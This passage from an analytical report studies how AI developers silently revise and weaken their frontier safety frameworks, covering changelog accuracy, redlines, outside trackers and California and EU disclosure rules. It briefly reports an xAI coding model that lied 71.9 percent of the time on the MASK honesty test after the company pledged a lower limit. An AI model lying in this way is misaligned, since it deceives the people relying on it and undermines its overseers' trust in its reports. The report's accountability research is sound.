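| Naver, first to second | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
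| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | No rate | No rate |

The eight revisions that had an account of what changed included 392 material changes. On the strict reading, the accounts left out 252 of these, or 64 percent (95 percent interval 59 to 69). On the lenient reading, they left out 118, or 30 percent (26 to 35).

Developers mentioned about a third of the changes, but only vaguely. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It describes this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, it removed the number, compared progress with "historical rates" instead, and told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions.

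xAI has no rate because it published nothing to check, so the overall figure leaves out the developer that explained least. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

One of xAI's unexplained changes removed a numerical limit on how often its models could lie in testing. In August 2025, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. According to Zhu, xAI replaced the number with a general standard in June 2026. Someone who reads only the current text cannot tell that it once included a numerical threshold.

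### Weakened commitments

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent, with an interval of 70 to 80 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, but leaving those changes out only lowers the share to 70 percent.

The 75 percent excludes 173 commitments that developers added, so the frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall. If the additions are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments in the second version of its framework.

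Developers were less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the lenient reading, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent, meaning that developers left them out entirely. Developers announced another 37 percent of weakenings only partly, in vague terms, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. The strict reading counts these partly announced changes as silent too, which raises the totals to 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings.

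The evidence for this difference is suggestive at best. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022, but the test treats every change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share a changelog. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were left out of the changelog more often than strengthenings. If it made no difference whether a change was a weakening or a strengthening, at least seven of the eight would lean the same way about 7 percent of the time, and four of the revisions have four or fewer strengthenings to compare against. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be most interested in what they added.

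### Prose, lists and redlines

Lists of changes left out less than prose announcements, with a strict rate of 61 percent compared with 70 percent, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight accounts as prose, 13 percent produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Zhu gives more weight to the number of items a developer published, because the strict rate tended to be lower when developers published more items (rank correlation −0.58). Eight revisions are too few to establish this either. A developer that changes more also has more to list, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when measured against items per material change.

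The evidence for redlines is better, though it comes from a single small revision. Anthropic made five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its policy, and the redline marks all five. On the strict reading, someone who read only the web page and the changelog would miss two of them. Anthropic published no statement of whether those two changes made the promise weaker or stronger, so even a reader of the redline has to work that out.

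### Different texts under one version number

Developers also replaced nine framework files without changing the version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. In August 2025, within two days of publishing its framework, xAI removed "AISI", the abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological-weapons filter.

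The only material differences are in Meta's version 1.1, which Meta published in February 2025 and had replaced by late March. The first file covered models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only matches them is no longer covered. It also reworded the condition under which it would not release a model. The first file's hash begins with 9fa301d and the second's with 8f88ef3. A contract or news report that cites "version 1.1" could refer to either file, and nobody could tell the two apart without a saved copy of the first.

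### How far the figures depend on the coders

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one error. The same model coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 rows on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. New copies of the model then coded those rows without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 rows, but no second person coded any rows independently.

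Zhu measures agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two other models' agreement with the final codes was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. Those last two scores are below 0.667, which Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The coders mostly disagreed about whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced".

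Such judgements have a large effect on the lenient rate, which fell from 53 to 30 percent after the re-examination. The published interval of 26 to 35 percent reflects chance variation but not changes in judgement. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, because most of the recoded rows went from silent to partly announced, and the strict rate counts both.

All the models belong to one family and may share the same mistakes. Their maker, Anthropic, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The results show no sign that the models favoured it, but it would be a useful check to have people with no stake in the outcome code a few hundred rows. Zhu has published the materials for doing this.

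The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a sentence contains three changed commitments and the developer mentions none of them, the coder records three silent changes when counting by commitment but only one when counting by sentence. Zhu therefore repeated the count with whole sections as the unit, treating a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

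A redlined revision always scores zero, because a redline shows every edit. A developer could get that perfect score by publishing a 40-page redline in which a reader would struggle to find the one change that matters.

Despite these problems, the main finding is fairly secure. By any of these counts, developers failed to clearly identify about half to two-thirds of their material changes. The share they did not mention at all is much less certain.

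### Judging the promises themselves

The silent revision rate measures how well a developer reports its changes, regardless of how good its promises are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the promises in the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A developer that copied the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would reach 54 percent.

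Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both lost points on some criteria. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but now says only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversee its decisions, but now refers to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that such edits may reflect learning, or a change in what the company discloses rather than in what it does. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company explains the edit.

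They contrast these cases with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came with extensive public reasoning and which they consider proof that developers can revise their frameworks more openly. Yet in Zhu's count, 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. Anthropic explained at length why it gave up the promise to pause, but said much less about the other changes. For example, it did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

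The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost".

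Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These objections matter more for the grades, which are averages of personal judgements, than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the old and new texts.

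Meta weakened one of its promises but reported the change properly. It used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The second version of this promise allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta recorded this plainly in its changelog as a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Because Meta disclosed the change, people who think the new rule is too weak can object to it.

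### Records kept by outsiders

The Midas Project, a non-profit group, runs a tracker called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced changes. It also tracks cases in which a company appears to have broken its own rules.

Gallagher, who writes for the group, describes one such case from February 2026. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable. It released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked about evaluations, a spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on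 a new model. The group kept a dated record of Google's statements, but it could only infer which model had been running.

Outside records can also be wrong. In July 2026, the tracking service ConductAtlas recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but it withdrew the record three months later. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the two copies of the document contained the same text, and that the service's software had mistaken menus, link labels or similar parts of the web page for part of the document. ConductAtlas left the withdrawn entry online with a dated correction, so anyone who had relied on it can find out what happened. Hashes would not have prevented the mistake, because a web page's hash changes when its menu does. They are more useful for fixed files such as PDFs.

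Some outside archives already run automatically. Open Terms Archive's *genai eu* collection has checked the terms of 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025. Safety frameworks change far less often than terms of use, so a similar archive of them would cost little to run. It would also have saved both texts of Meta's version 1.1.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. As Zhu summarises it, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define the term. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling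 and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must review their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

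Zhu argues that a developer can meet either duty with a vague account. For example, Microsoft's line about "adjusting the update cadence" gives both a change and a reason. There is no sign yet that the laws have made accounts clearer. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before 2026 and 67 percent for the five since, but eight revisions are too few to judge SB 53's effect.

According to Gallagher, New York's RAISE Act takes the same basic approach as California by requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it. She objects that such laws let companies write the rules others will judge them by, then change those rules when they become inconvenient.

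California may go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of development (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals). Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes them as recommendations for legislation, so they are not yet binding. If they became law, a company could no longer weaken its framework below the state's minimum, but none of the listed proposals covers how it should report changes above that minimum.

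State rules may not last. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state rules. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a response from the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who names the public disclosure of testing as an area where common federal standards make sense. Under such a law, the duty to justify changes might survive only if Congress included it.

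### Two frameworks at one company

A developer can also have more than one framework, which makes it harder to tell which promises the law covers. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit legal requirements. The second commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control.

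In September, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by publishing no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rejects the accusation and says it complies with the law, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report of a *Fortune* story. OpenAI had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which The Midas Project says has no separate category for loss of control. Whichever side is right, customers who want to know what OpenAI promised about these models have to read two documents and decide how they relate.

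Anthropic likewise handles its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A legal duty to report changes in the framework alone would not cover revisions to the policy, such as the one that dropped the promise to pause.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement.

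The proposal would require little work from developers, who have both texts and know what they changed. Regulators would not have to decide what a good framework contains, which should appeal even to people such as the policy writer Dean Ball, who, as Gallagher reports, thinks AI moves too fast for lawmakers to set technical standards. The coding results also suggest that the duty is workable. A regulator would mainly need to check which changes were material, and coders agreed closely on that, although they disagreed about how well a developer had announced a change.

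Redlines are less useful for rewritten policies than Zhu suggests. A redline of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would mark almost all the text as changed, and readers would learn little from it about what happened to each of the 69 commitments traced from version 2.2. Readers of a rewrite need a list that accounts for each commitment, though a redline may be enough for a small revision. A regulator could require both, since comparison software produces the redline in seconds.

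Developers would also have to label the direction of each change, and they have an obvious interest in which label they choose. Of the material changes Zhu coded, 54 went in both directions, and a company could honestly present any of these as an improvement. Readers can dispute the label if they have the old text. The duty should therefore require developers to keep every earlier version online and publish its hash, which would also rule out quiet replacements like Meta's. Neither the California duty nor the EU duty, as Zhu describes them, includes this requirement.

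The more serious drawback is that a duty to list changes covers only promises a developer has already made. Publicly listing 56 weakened commitments is embarrassing, and a company can avoid that next time by promising less or by writing "may" from the start. Stelling and colleagues already find that most frameworks use discretionary language for decisions as important as pausing development. The duty would work best alongside minimum standards like those California is considering, because developers could not then avoid it by removing commitments from their frameworks.

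The EU's AI Office could start comparing the versions itself and publishing the changes that companies' changelogs leave out. It would not need a new law, because it already receives every update from the companies that signed the code.
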